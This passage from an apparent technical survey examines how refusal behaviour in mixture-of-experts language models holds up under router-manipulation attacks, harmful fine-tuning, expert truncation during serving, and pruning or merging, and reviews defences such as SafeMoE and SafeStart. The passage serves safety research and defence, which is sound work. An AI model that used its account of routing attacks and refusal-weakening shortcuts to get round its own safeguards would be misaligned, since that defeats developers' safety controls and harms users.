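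Switching experts off is a better test of whether refusal is spread across them. Sun and colleagues disabled random experts in some tests and the five or ten experts most used on safety data in others. MESA usually kept more of its safety than the original model or the *SAFEX* method did. When they halved the weight of DeepSeek's routed experts relative to its shared ones, the MESA model still responded safely to 93% of WildJailbreak prompts, so its refusals did not depend on the routed experts having full weight.

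Another test used an attack that interferes directly with the router's selections. On DeepSeek, it never succeeded against MESA, but succeeded 15.4% of the time against the *SAFEX* method and 22.7% against GRPO. It also never succeeded against supervised fine-tuning or STAIR with DPO, which are not designed to distribute refusal. Training the whole network on enough safety data may have made refusal in these two models robust to changes in routing, though with a large loss of ability.

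### The case against training every expert

Loss of ability is the best-supported objection, though the evidence is narrower than it first appears. During GRPO training, every expert in Qwen could change, yet GSM8K accuracy barely moved. Damage seems to depend on the data, the size of the updates and the routing, as well as on how many experts are trained. The GRPO result does not show that every expert learned to refuse, because ordinary training can leave many experts nearly unchanged.

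MoE designers also want experts to specialise, and putting refusal in every routed expert would bring back the duplication that shared experts reduce. Storing it would take few parameters. A rank-1 adapter on each expert's output matrix in Qwen3-30B-A3B would need 2,816 parameters, or 17 million for all 6,144 experts, less than 0.06% of the model. Recognising when to refuse is harder. Experts in later layers may be able to use a harmfulness signal that earlier layers have already computed, but experts in the first layers would have to act before the request's meaning has been computed.

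Training could also make the model refuse more harmless requests, as happened when Liang and colleagues trained randomly chosen experts. None of MESA's seven safety tests and six ability tests measures this over-refusal, so MESA's effect on it is unknown.

Spreading refusal across many experts may also be unnecessary. In Sun and colleagues' tests, safety rose quickly with the first few percent of experts and then levelled off. For models with shared experts, Meng and colleagues propose training refusal into those experts as a fallback alongside defences that depend on the router. However, they got mixed results when they trained shared and routed experts together.

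*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) avoids the problem with a method called REX, which moves hazardous knowledge into a few experts that a developer can remove. In three MoE models, REX reduced accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 79–83% to 30–34%, and accuracy on MMLU fell by 4 to 6 points. If the remaining experts lack the knowledge needed to do harm, it matters less whether all of them refuse. The method only works for harm that depends on knowledge the model can do without, and writing a threatening letter, for example, requires little of that.

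### Dropping experts during training

Another approach is to vary which experts run during safety training, so that different combinations have to produce the refusal. No published study appears to have done this with DPO or any other safety loss. The conference slides for *SAFEX* list better routing redundancy as future work.

Related methods aim to make models better or more efficient, and the papers describing them do not measure refusal. Some share only the name. In *Switch Transformers* (2021), "expert dropout" means switching off more of the units inside each expert during fine-tuning, at a rate of 0.4 compared with 0.1 elsewhere, while every expert stays available to the router. *MoEC* (2022) is closer because it removes random experts from the router's list of candidates, so tokens go to others. *Sparse MoE as the New Dropout* (2023) trains with a fixed, randomly initialised router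 and gradually activates more experts. *Approximating Two-Layer Feedforward Networks for Efficient Transformers* (2023) uses expert dropout with an entropy term to balance how often experts run.

In the closest recent work, Teng, Li and Wen (2026) study what happens when a token reaches a second-choice expert. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* argues that balancing the number of tokens per expert does not make the less favoured experts competent. Their pretraining method gives more weight to experts with high losses on the tokens they process. It does not change the routing, so an expert still learns only from tokens the router sends to it. In a model with 10.3 billion parameters, the method raised the average score on seven benchmarks from 66.3% to 67.7%. When Teng and colleagues forced tokens through middle-ranked experts, the resulting increase in loss was 4.3% smaller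 than with standard training. The experts also became more specialised, which suggests that specialisation and robustness to misrouting can improve together. But most of the harm from misrouting remained, and the test did not involve refusal.

A DPO version could borrow the removal step from *MoEC*. For each preference pair, the trainer would remove a random set of experts from each layer, run both answers through the remaining experts, and update only the experts' weights. Freezing the routers would keep them from learning a shortcut, and using the same removals for both answers would keep the comparison fair.

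Randomly removing experts during training would mainly train the runners-up, which the router ranks just below its usual choices. Suppose the trainer removes each of a layer's 128 experts with a probability of 50%. The router still picks the eight highest-scoring experts that remain, so the expert it ranks 16th for a token runs 25% of the time, but the one it ranks 40th runs about once in 57,000 tokens. The runners-up are the most likely replacements when a jailbreak changes the routing slightly, but a large change could still activate untrained experts. To train every expert, the trainer would have to select experts at random regardless of their scores.

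Randomising expert selection in all 48 layers at once would probably reduce the model's text to nonsense. Randomising one layer per pair would disrupt the text less. With 41,251 pairs of 100-token answers, as many as Meng and colleagues used, each expert would still see about 10,700 randomly assigned answer tokens per pass through the data. But the other 47 layers might produce the refusal by themselves, and the DPO signal would then fade before the randomly selected experts had learned much. The trainer would need to randomise enough layers to prevent this while keeping the text readable.

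Removing experts also complicates the choice of reference model. Suppose the full model favours the refusal over the harmful answer by 10 in log-probability, but with some experts removed it favours the harmful answer by 10. If the reference keeps all its experts, the margin starts at −2 with $\beta = 0.1$, and the loss correctly treats this as a pair that needs work. But removal also makes text less predictable, which lowers the log-probability of long answers more than short ones. If every token loses 0.1, a 300-token harmful answer loses 30 and a 20-token refusal loses 2. This alone raises the starting margin by 2.8, as if the model had already learned to refuse. Removing the same experts from the reference avoids this problem, but requires running the reference again for every new set of removals. It also sets a lower target where removal has weakened refusal most.

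Training would also need to remove experts for harmless requests, with helpful answers preferred over refusals. If experts were missing only for harmful requests, the model could learn to refuse whenever its hidden states looked unusual. It would then pass a test of refusal on random routes, but it would also refuse harmless questions whose wording led to an uncommon selection of experts.

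## What happens when experts are aligned separately and then combined?

A developer can also give each expert its own preference training before combining them. An "expert" here is a whole language model, an adapter that changes how a base model behaves, or a branch, meaning a copy of a model trained on its own data. Unlike a feed-forward block, each one can write complete answers, so each can have its own DPO or RLHF run. These experts have already learned different things when they are combined, whereas the experts in a model upcycled from one aligned model start as copies. The combined model's response to a harmful request therefore depends on how it weights the experts.

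### One adapter for safety, one for helpfulness

*MidPO* starts from Alpaca-7B, a dense model, and trains two LoRA adapters on PKU-SafeRLHF, one for safety and one for helpfulness. In each of 32 layers, both adapters change the matrix that maps the feed-forward result back to the hidden state. The safety adapter learns only from pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer.

Each adapter trains with a version of DPO that has an added threshold $d$:

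$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(m - d)\big], \qquad d = \max\big(0,\; r(q,a^+) - r(q,a^-)\big).$$

Here $m$ is the usual DPO margin, and $r$ is the score from a reward model for the adapter's own goal. With a threshold of 4, the factor on a pair's gradient is still one half at a margin of 4, compared with 0.018 in plain DPO, so training continues longest on pairs where one answer is clearly better.

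A router then sets a weight for each adapter at every token and layer:

$$y = Wx + g_s(x)\,B_sA_s x + g_h(x)\,B_hA_h x.$$

$W$ is the original matrix, and $g_s$ and $g_h$ are the weights of the safety and helpfulness adapters. Each weight has its own sigmoid, so both can be close to 1 at once, and both adapters run on every token. The router has 722 million parameters, about a tenth as many as the base model. As *MidPO* writes the formula, however, the router has no nonlinear step before the sigmoid, so a router with 11,009 parameters for each weight in each layer could compute the same function.

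To train the router, *MidPO* freezes everything else and applies DPO to one combined set of pairs. In each pair, the more helpful answer is preferred unless a safety model rates it as unsafe, in which case the other answer is preferred. The loss also penalises safety weights above 0 and helpfulness weights below 1. This penalty pushes the router towards turning the safety adapter off, and the router has to learn from the pairs when to turn it on.

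The table gives results on Do-Not-Answer, a set of 939 risky requests. A win means a reward model scored the answer above Alpaca-7B's answer to the same request. The figures for fixed weights and the single model come from subtracting the reported gaps from *MidPO*'s scores.

| Model | Safety wins | Helpfulness wins |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO for safety | 74.8% | 36.7% |
| Plain DPO for helpfulness | 52.6% | 51.4% |
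| Safety adapter alone | 85.1% | 34.9% |
| Helpfulness adapter alone | 63.1% | 76.0% |
| Both adapters, weights fixed at 0.5 | 69.5% | 56.7% |
| Single model, DPO on the router's pairs | 84.7% | 67.5% |
| *MidPO* (both adapters and router) | 88.7% | 70.3% |

Combining separately aligned experts works, but using separate experts accounts for little of the gain. A single model trained on the router's pairs came within 4.0 points of the combined model on safety and 2.9 on helpfulness. The way *MidPO* ranks the pairs, using helpfulness to choose among safe answers, seems to matter more than training separate adapters for safety and helpfulness.

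Win rates are also a poor measure of how often the model refuses. An answer can be safer than Alpaca-7B's and still be harmful. The thresholds in training came from the same reward models that judged these answers, which favours *MidPO*. With the reward models as judges, *MidPO* beat Safe RLHF, which adds a safety constraint to RLHF, by 7.5 points on safety and 16.2 on helpfulness across three test sets. With GPT-4o as the judge, the leads were 6.4 and 7.3 points.

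The human evaluation is inconclusive. Eight people compared answers to 100 questions from PKU-SafeRLHF, and their six win rates are within 0.1 points of those from DeepSeek-V3, an automated judge. But DeepSeek-V3 judged answers to a different test set, so one of the two tables probably contains copied figures.

### Dividing the preferences between experts

*MidPO*'s designers decided in advance which expert would learn safety. *Mix- and MoE-DPO* leaves the division to training. It defines the combined model as a mixture of $K$ policies:

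$$\pi(a\mid q) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k(q)\,\pi_k(a\mid q).$$

Each expert $k$ has its own policy $\pi_k$ and its own reward $r_k$, and the weights $w_k$ sum to one. Ordinary DPO uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which one reward explains every human choice. Here, each choice may come from any of the $K$ rewards:

$$P(a^+ \succ a^- \mid q) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k(q)\,\sigma\big(r_k(q,a^+) - r_k(q,a^-)\big).$$

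The data do not reveal which reward lies behind a given choice, so the method estimates this as it trains. Each round has four steps:

1. For each pair, calculate every expert's responsibility $q_k$. This is the expert's weight multiplied by the probability it gives to the human choice, rescaled so that the responsibilities sum to one.
2. Train each expert with a DPO-style loss on the pair, multiplied by its responsibility.
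3. Recalculate each expert's reward from its new probabilities.
4. Move the weights towards the responsibilities. Mix-DPO uses the same weights for every prompt and sets them to the average responsibilities, while MoE-DPO trains a gating network to predict the responsibilities from the prompt.

This is a variational method, meaning it maximises a lower bound on the likelihood of the human choices instead of the likelihood itself. The bound is exact when the responsibilities follow the formula in step 1.

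Once one expert handles a kind of harmful request well, an expert that handles it badly learns almost nothing from it, because its responsibility is low. Suppose two experts have equal weights, and on some harmful request the first gives a probability of 0.95 to the human preference for refusing, while the second gives it 0.02. Their responsibilities are about 0.98 and 0.02. Ordinary DPO would multiply the second expert's gradient by 0.98, but here its responsibility reduces that factor to about 0.02. The experts start out similar and share the early training, so each may learn to refuse some requests before they diverge, but the loss does not require every expert to refuse.

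The mixture formula mixes the probabilities of whole answers, which is equivalent to drawing one expert at random according to the weights and letting it write the entire answer. The attack success rate on a request is therefore guaranteed to be the weighted average of the experts' rates. If a safety expert answers a harmful request 2% of the time and a second expert answers it 60% of the time, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give a combined rate of 7.8%. If both answer it 2% of the time, the combined rate is 2% whatever weights the gate assigns.

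The guarantee fails if the software mixes experts one token at a time. One expert may then have to continue a harmful answer that another began, and training on complete refusals includes few examples of stopping partway through such an answer.

The reported experiments use only GPT-2, a small, old model, and involve no refusals. In the first, Mix-DPO trained three output heads on a shared GPT-2 to write film reviews that were positive, informative and grammatical. Compared with plain DPO, the mixture raised the sentiment score from 0.610 to 0.654 and the grammar score from 0.216 to 0.241, but lowered informativeness from 0.363 to 0.326. The heads hardly specialised, with their average responsibilities moving from one third each to about 0.31, 0.34 and 0.35. Keeping the weights fixed at one third gave nearly the same scores as learning them.

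The mixture also scored below all three of its heads on informativeness, where they scored between 0.342 and 0.396. If each whole answer came from a single head, the mixture should score between its best and worst heads. The shortfall is small enough to be chance, but mixing the heads token by token could also produce it.

In the second experiment, MoE-DPO trained two heads on film and book reviews. The gate initially identified the type of prompt correctly about 65% of the time. The sentiment score rose from 0.603 to 0.639 on films and from 0.648 to 0.734 on books. Freezing the gate made no difference on films and lowered the book score to 0.709. These results show that the method can train experts at a scale far below that of current models, on a task where choosing the wrong expert does little harm.

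### When DPO reaches the router

*MidPO* trains its router with DPO and reports good results. However, Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *Token-Level LLM Collaboration via FUSIONROUTE* that applying DPO to an entire router often makes it worse at selecting experts, because its final layer overfits to the preference pairs. The two ablations in their main text test other parts of the method, so the size of this effect is less clear than its direction.

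FusionRoute is a router that is itself a language model. At each token, a linear layer on top of it selects one of several specialised models. FusionRoute then adds its own log-probabilities to those of the selected model, which is equivalent to multiplying the two sets of probabilities and rescaling the results. Suppose the selected model gives a probability of 0.90 to a word that begins a harmful answer and 0.01 to one that begins a refusal, while the router gives them 0.01 and 0.90. The products are equal, so the two words become equally likely. The router can therefore make a refusal more likely through its own probabilities, as well as through its choice of model.

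Xiong and colleagues protect expert selection by applying the preference loss only to the router's language model, not to the selection layer. The selection layer still depends on hidden states that this loss changes, so they also mix in ordinary supervised examples, which train the language model and the selection layer together.

The preference loss depends on the selected expert because it adds a fixed term to the router's margin. This term is $\beta$ times the difference between the expert's log-probabilities for the preferred and rejected answers. If that difference is 30 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the term is 3 and the router's gradient is initially multiplied by 0.05. If the difference is −30, the gradient is initially multiplied by 0.95. The router therefore learns most from pairs where the expert assigns a higher probability to the rejected answer.

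This term would be a problem for short refusals because it sums log-probabilities without dividing by length. If the expert gives each token an average log-probability of −1, a 20-token refusal totals −20 and a 300-token harmful answer totals −300. The term is then 28, and the router learns almost nothing from the pair, even if the expert would readily write the harmful answer. Anyone using the method for safety would have to correct for length.

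With three 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 specialists, FusionRoute averaged 0.566 on five benchmarks of mathematics, programming and instruction following. A single model with the same training but no experts averaged 0.536, and the best specialist averaged 0.512. With 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 models, FusionRoute scored 0.426 and the single model 0.394. None of the benchmarks measures safety.

Xiong and colleagues also prove that selection alone has limits. In their construction, every sequence of expert choices looks equally good for the first half of an answer, but only one allows a good second half. With three experts and a 20-token answer, that is one of 59,049 sequences. A simpler limit is that a router that only selects among experts cannot produce a refusal at a point in the answer where none of them would refuse.

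### Branches with their own post-training

*Train Separately, Merge Together*, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), describes BAR, a method that gives each expert its own training pipeline. BAR starts from a dense, instruction-trained model with 7 billion parameters and trains separate branches for mathematics, code, tool use and safety. The mathematics and code branches go through further pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The safety branch has only supervised fine-tuning, on examples of refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, so the results do not show how DPO or RLHF would affect it.

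During training, each branch has two feed-forward experts per layer, a new one and a frozen "anchor" copied from the starting model. BAR then puts the four new experts and the anchor into one model, averages the other parameters that changed, and trains a router on 5% of the fine-tuning data. All five experts run on every token unless the developer limits how many are used.

An earlier method, Branch-Train-MiX, also trained separate copies of a model and joined them with a router, but for pretraining. Ai2's researchers adapted it as a baseline by giving it the same data and training stages. The table averages four safety tests (HarmBench, TrustLLM, WildGuard and DAN) and separately lists over-refusal, measured by the share of harmless requests in WildJailbreak that the model answered.

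| Model | Four safety tests | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 39.1 | 100.0 |
| Mathematics branch | 69.2 | 100.0 |
| Code branch | 69.4 | 99.2 |
| Tool-use branch | 74.1 | 99.2 |
| Safety branch | 96.2 | 88.4 |
| BAR, all experts | 95.5 | 88.0 |
| Branch-Train-MiX, all experts | 95.2 | 88.8 |
| Weights averaged into one dense model | 73.5 | 98.8 |
| One dense model, retrained on all the data | 91.4 | 98.8 |

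BAR refused harmful requests nearly as reliably as the safety branch, and it refused harmless ones slightly more often. Averaging the branches' weights without a router lost about 40% of the safety branch's gain over the starting model, even though these branches had skipped the further pretraining. When the branches had gone through that pretraining, averaging destroyed the model's abilities.

*Train Separately, Merge Together* offers thin evidence for its claim that separate branches protect safety from later reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. On the paper's combined safety score, which includes the over-refusal test, BAR scored 94.0 and the retrained dense model 92.8. Reinforcement learning raised the mathematics branch's safety score from 72.7 to 75.4 and lowered the code branch's from 77.3 to 75.3.

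The practical benefit of separate branches is that the code or mathematics expert can be upgraded without retraining the safety expert. Replacing the code expert with a better one changed the combined safety score only from 94.3 to 94.0, and upgrading the mathematics expert raised it from 92.9 to 94.0. The router still needed retraining each time, and its training data had to include safety examples.

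### Does one safety expert make the others safe?

The training recipes suggest that combining separately aligned experts does not change the experts themselves. BAR freezes every expert before it trains the router, and *MidPO* freezes both adapters. A helpfulness adapter that seldom refuses therefore stays the same after the merge. The safety expert can change what the combined model writes, but only in proportion to its routing weight.

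A version of BAR without the safety expert, which kept the other four experts and had its own router, had a combined safety score of 74.9, compared with 94.0 for the full model. The gap in refusal is probably wider than these 19 points, because the combined score includes an over-refusal test that rewards answering harmless requests. If the smaller model answered 99% of those requests, as its branches did, it averaged about 69 on the other four tests, compared with 95.5 for the full model.

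*MidPO*'s test with fixed weights provides similar evidence. When fixed weights of 0.5 replaced the router, safety wins fell by 19 points and ended closer to the helpfulness adapter's than to the safety adapter's. But these weights also halved the strength of both adapters. Setting both weights to 1 would have shown whether the safety adapter keeps its effect when both adapters run at full strength.

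A dedicated safety expert therefore makes refusal depend on routing again. The dependence is weaker than in a model that runs 8 of 128 experts, because *MidPO* and BAR normally run all their experts, so a poor routing decision lowers the safety expert's weight but does not necessarily remove it. It is also weaker than in *Dialectics of Alignment*, where the experts are unsafe by design. Still, *MidPO*'s penalty pushes the safety weight towards zero when nothing in the request leads the router to raise it, so a harmful request that is routed as harmless would get mostly the helpfulness adapter.

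When BAR's developers limited it to one active expert per token, its combined safety score was still 86.5, but its mathematics score fell from 56.2 to 12.2, below the starting model's 23.6. This suggests that the router was no longer choosing experts well. It may have sent a large share of all tokens to the safety expert, so the safety score does not show that the other experts refuse harmful requests. A direct test would send harmful requests only to the other experts and count the refusals.

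The alternative is to align every branch before merging. None of these four papers tests this, but BAR includes a partial version, comparing branches trained only on their own subject with branches that also saw general instruction data. The general data raised the safety score from 43.2 to 72.7 in the mathematics branch, from 65.4 to 77.3 in the code branch and from 73.2 to 79.1 in the tool-use branch. With it, the code branch scored 0.7 points lower on code, and the other two improved at their own subjects. A branch can evidently become safer without losing its speciality, and a natural next step would be to add the safety branch's data to every branch.

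In BAR, aligning the four new branches would not align the anchor, which stays frozen throughout and comes from the starting model, the one with the lowest safety scores in the table. Aligning the starting model first would not be enough either, because the new experts begin from the weights it had before its instruction training. A developer would have to align the anchor and each branch, then retrain all the branches, because BAR's branches depend on the anchor they trained with.

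Even if every expert refuses a harmful request in its own model, the combined model would be certain to refuse only if it mixed whole answers. BAR and *MidPO* combine experts inside each layer, where the experts could interfere with each other. The combined model would need its own safety tests, including tests with unusual weightings of the experts.

Giving every branch the same safety training could also increase over-refusal in mathematics and code. The safety branch refused 11.6% of the harmless requests. The dense model retrained on all four subjects together refused only 1.2%, but it scored about five points lower than the safety branch on the other safety tests. Branches trained on safety examples alongside their own subject might show a similar trade-off.

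## Does refusal survive later fine-tuning, compression and faster serving?

After a model is released, customers often fine-tune it on their own data, engineers compress it to fit cheaper hardware, and serving software may run fewer experts per token to save time. People make these changes for reasons unrelated to safety, but each one alters which experts run, their inputs or their weights. The changes test how much refusal depends on a few experts and on tokens being routed to them as usual.

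### Fine-tuning shifts the routes of harmful requests

Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, measured how far fine-tuning moves the routing of harmful requests. Let $p_{\text{aligned}}(x)$ be the router's softmax scores for all the experts in a layer before fine-tuning, and $p_{\text{tuned}}(x)$ the scores afterwards, both at the last token of a harmful request $x$. The drift is

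$$d(x) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{aligned}}(x)\,\|\,p_{\text{tuned}}(x)\big).$$

OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite were each fine-tuned in two separate runs, one on 5,500 ordinary instruction examples and the other on 5,000 dialogue summaries mixed with 500 harmful examples. Drift and attack success rate (ASR) rose together in all six runs, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.99 across checkpoints. Even the ordinary examples raised both, though the harmful mixture raised ASR much more.

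These correlations are weaker evidence than their size suggests, because any two quantities that grow during training will correlate. The drift was also small, below 0.003 in every run. If the plotted values are ordinary KL divergences, Pinsker's inequality limits the average shift to about 4% of a layer's routing probability. That could swap experts that were nearly tied for selection, but it is far from wholesale rerouting.

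The slides for the 2026 conference version, *SafeMoE*, add a more direct test. When Kim and colleagues gave the fine-tuned model the aligned model's routing, it produced fewer harmful answers, so the changed routes had caused some of the damage. Liang and colleagues ran the reverse test by forcing a safety-trained OLMoE back onto the routes it used before safety training, and harmful answers returned.

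Changes in routing are unlikely to be the whole cause. In their main runs, Kim and colleagues put LoRA adapters only on the attention matrices, so the experts and routers kept their original weights. Training just 0.015% of OLMoE's parameters still raised its ASR from 0% to 62%. The experts that had supported refusal stopped doing so once attention gave them different inputs. Training refusal into every expert would not by itself prevent this, because an expert's output depends on its input as well as its weights.

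### Holding the routes in place

SafeMoE, the method that Kim and colleagues propose, adds a penalty on drift to fine-tuning:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,l}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{softmax}(z^{(l)}_{\text{aligned}}(x)/\tau)\,\|\,\mathrm{softmax}(z^{(l)}(x)/\tau)\big).$$

Here $z^{(l)}$ stands for the router's scores in layer $l$, and the average covers all layers and a set of 100 harmful requests. A temperature $\tau$ below 1 concentrates the penalty on the highest-scoring experts. The trainer records the aligned model's scores once, fine-tunes as usual, and by default applies the penalty once per pass through the data. This added about 2% to training time. The penalty needs no example refusals because it compares only routing scores.

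The table gives ASR in percent on plain harmful requests. The first three models were trained on the mixture of summaries and harmful examples, and their ability score measures summary quality. The other five were trained on 500 harmful examples alone, and their ability score is accuracy on a general-knowledge test.

| Model | ASR before fine-tuning | ASR after | ASR after, with SafeMoE | Ability after | Ability after, with SafeMoE |
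|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 0 | 62 | 5 | 49.3 | 48.9 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 3 | 49 | 0 | 50.4 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0 | 70 | 1 | 52.0 | 51.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2 | 84 | 7 | 77.5 | 79.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 67 | 4 | 89.1 | 88.8 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 2 | 83 | 2 | 80.7 | 81.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7 | 79 | 3 | 89.5 | 89.8 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 7 | 78 | 8 | 66.5 | 78.4 |

SafeMoE brought ASR back to within five points of its original value in all eight models, with little loss of ability. Its weakest result was when OLMoE was fine-tuned to write database queries, where it lowered ASR from 64% to 17%. Adding safe examples to the summary data, an older defence designed for dense models, left ASR at 46% in OLMoE, 11% in Qwen1.5-MoE and 25% in DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

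The penalty also reduced ASR from 58% to 2% when Kim and colleagues fine-tuned all of OLMoE's parameters, including the experts. They take this as confirmation that routing is central to safety in MoE models, but another explanation fits equally well. The model may keep refusing because the experts still receive familiar inputs, with the stable routes partly a by-product. A router's scores are dot products with the hidden state, so holding 64 scores steady in each of OLMoE's 16 layers also holds the hidden states steady in many directions. Penalising changes along an equal number of random directions would help to distinguish the two explanations.

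Applying the penalty only to the upper half of OLMoE's layers, where drift was largest, worked about as well as applying it to all of them. RASA, by contrast, did most of its training in the first four layers. Refusal may be easiest to add by changing the inputs to later layers, and easiest to protect in layers where the model has already detected that a request is harmful.

SafeMoE preserves the routes that the aligned model already uses and does not teach any expert to refuse. If a jailbreak activated experts that never supported refusal, the penalty would not fix that weakness. Kim and colleagues tested only plain requests. They also did not measure over-refusal, which matters because SafeMoE often gave the experts most active on harmful requests more weight than they had in the aligned model.

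### Running fewer experts per token

Serving software can speed up an MoE model by having the router select fewer experts, so that the GPU reads fewer expert weights from memory for each token. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues tested whether this weakens refusal. They kept about two thirds of the experts the router would normally select, a setting that earlier work recommends for preserving accuracy, and gave each model 472 harmful requests. Text generation was 15% to 28% faster with eight requests running together.

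The table gives results under one published jailbreak template for the seven models in their main test.

| Model | Experts kept | Rescales gate weights | ASR with all experts | Change in ASR (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 3 of 4 | no | 46.6% | +18.4 |
| OLMoE | 6 of 8 | no | 24.2% | +9.5 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 4 of 6 | no | 43.6% | +6.6 |
| Ling-lite-1.5 | 4 of 6 | yes | 41.7% | +0.8 |
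| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 of 4 | yes | 6.6% | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6 of 8 | yes | 10.0% | −4.2 |
| Moonlight-16B | 4 of 6 | yes | 86.9% | −5.3 |

The three increases at the top are statistically significant. Human labels confirmed a smaller rise in Qwen1.5-MoE, but the 2.5-point rise they showed in DeepSeek-V2-Lite could be due to chance. Qwen3-30B-A3B and Moonlight became safer by more than the 2.75 points that repeated runs of an unchanged model could produce. DeepSeekMoE-16B and Qwen2-57B had significant increases only when the researchers removed more experts.

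Ordinary quality checks would have missed the problem, because accuracy on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, fell by at most 1.8 points. A general loss of accuracy does not explain the rise in ASR. A version of Qwen1.5-MoE with 4-bit weights lost more accuracy than the truncated one, yet its ASR fell by 8.5 points.

The third column of the table suggests that ASR rises because some models don't rescale their gate weights when experts are dropped. Suppose a token's four selected experts have gate weights of 0.20, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04. Without rescaling, dropping the last expert lowers their sum from 0.40 to 0.36, so the routed experts as a group contribute about a tenth less. A model that rescales makes up the loss by giving more weight to the remaining experts. All five models that don't rescale, including the two later additions, had a significant rise in ASR at some level of truncation.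 Of the four that rescale, only Qwen3-30B-A3B had a significant rise, and only with two of its eight experts left, when its accuracy had already collapsed.

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues then separated the two effects of truncation, which lowers the total gate weight and removes experts. Lowering the gate weights while keeping every selected expert raised ASR in all three affected models, but removing experts while restoring the total weight raised it only in Qwen1.5-MoE. In OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, refusal therefore depended on how strongly the routed experts contributed, and removing the lowest-ranked experts had no detectable effect of its own.

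Other ways of running fewer experts can do more harm. One method, which adds experts until their combined weight reaches a threshold, raised ASR in Qwen1.5-MoE by 30.1 points. Another, which skips experts whose weight is far below the top expert's, caused no significant rise at a similar average number of experts.

### The prompt and the first few tokens

When truncation makes a response harmful, the change usually starts at the beginning of the response. In Qwen1.5-MoE, 101 responses turned from safe to harmful, and 92 of them differed from the original response at the first generated token. Once a model starts to comply, it tends to continue.

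Running fewer experts on the prompt also changes the information that attention carries into the whole answer, even if all the experts run afterwards. Running fewer experts on only the prompt and the first generated token reproduced 91% of the increase in Qwen1.5-MoE and 62% in OLMoE. Prompt tokens before the last one accounted for nearly all of this effect in OLMoE but only about 40% in Qwen1.5-MoE.

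Truncation also moved the hidden state at the last prompt token along the refusal direction, towards its position for harmless requests. Moving it back along that direction alone removed 97% of the increase due to the first token in Qwen1.5-MoE and 71% in OLMoE. Moving it along random directions had no such effect.

The paper's remedy, SafeStart, runs all the selected experts for the prompt and the first eight generated tokens, then switches to fewer experts. With SafeStart, the attack success rate (ASR) in the three affected models was between 0.6 points below and 1.3 points above its original level. On 889 new requests, truncation alone raised ASR by 5.8 to 21.4 points, compared with 0.6 to 2.6 points with SafeStart. SafeStart kept at least 85% of the gain in generation speed, because most tokens in a response come after the eighth.

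SafeStart also worked with LExI, which gives each layer its own fixed number of experts. On a separate set of requests, LExI raised OLMoE's ASR from 15.6% to 46.4%, and adding SafeStart lowered it to 18.5%.

SafeStart restores the model's original refusal rate but does not raise it further. Qwen1.5-MoE still answered 46% of the requests under this jailbreak. The method also relies on the model deciding early in its response whether to refuse. Under a different template, Ling-lite's attack success rate rose by 12.5 points with SafeStart and 6.8 points with plain truncation. In DeepSeekMoE-16B, the first token did not account for the increase. The researchers did not test attacks designed with SafeStart in mind.

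### Pruning and merging experts

Compression changes the stored model, whereas truncation leaves every expert in memory. Pruning deletes experts, merging replaces several with one, quantization stores weights at lower precision, and weight sparsity sets individual weights to zero. Ready-made pruning is already available. *reap expert pruning*, a documentation page from the widely used open-source serving project vLLM, includes an example that compresses Qwen3-30B-A3B.

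*Unmasking the Hidden Fairness, Bias, and Safety Costs of Compression* (Szentmiklossy, Lasby and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct study of how these methods affect safety. It tested pruning, merging, quantization and weight sparsity on Qwen3-30B-A3B and ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B, varying the proportion of safety data. Pruning and merging were highly sensitive to that proportion, and merging gave the least stable results overall. Quantization was generally more stable but not neutral, and weight sparsity sometimes caused large shifts. Some heavily pruned models appeared more stable on certain fairness benchmarks even though their answers to the same prompts had moved further from the original model's. The abstract gives no effect sizes, so these findings establish a risk but don't show how much refusal a model is likely to lose.

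Merging could be unstable because it removes some of the router's control. Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2026), in *REAP the Experts*, show that this loss causes an error that merging cannot avoid. Suppose experts $E_1$ and $E_2$ have gate weights $g_1$ and $g_2$, and an engineer replaces both with their average, weighted by $g_1+g_2$. On a given input, the layer's output changes by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(g_1-g_2)\,(E_2-E_1).$$

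The change is zero only if the two experts produce the same output or the router gives them equal weights. If the router selects $E_1$ alone on a harmful request, the merged expert supplies half of $E_1$'s contribution towards refusal and half of whatever $E_2$ would have added. Pruning leaves the surviving experts unchanged but removes the deleted expert's entire contribution.

Pruning methods estimate each expert's importance on a sample of text called calibration data. REAP (Lasby et al.) scores experts by their gate weights and the size of their outputs on that sample. It removed half the experts from two very large models with almost no loss on code generation. An expert that contributes strongly only on harmful requests could look unimportant if the sample contains no such requests, which would explain why the share of safety data matters.

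The choice of calibration data changes what a pruned model can do. *Benchmarking Composable Compression Techniques in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) used REAP to prune 30% of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and varied only that data. The score on HumanEval, a programming test, was 28.1% after calibration on general web text and 72.0% after calibration on mathematics, while scores on school maths problems stayed between 88% and 90%. But on MBPP, another programming test, web text gave the best result of the four datasets. Matching the calibration data to an ability therefore doesn't reliably preserve it, so adding harmful prompts to the data might not reliably preserve refusal.

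Engineers often adjust a compressed model to recover lost ability. *Beyond Retraining-Free MoE Compression* (2026) found that compression changed three safety-related measures of behaviour more than the adjustment did. Because the adjustment aims only at efficiency and ability, the paper recommends a separate safety evaluation afterwards.

### What the differences between models imply

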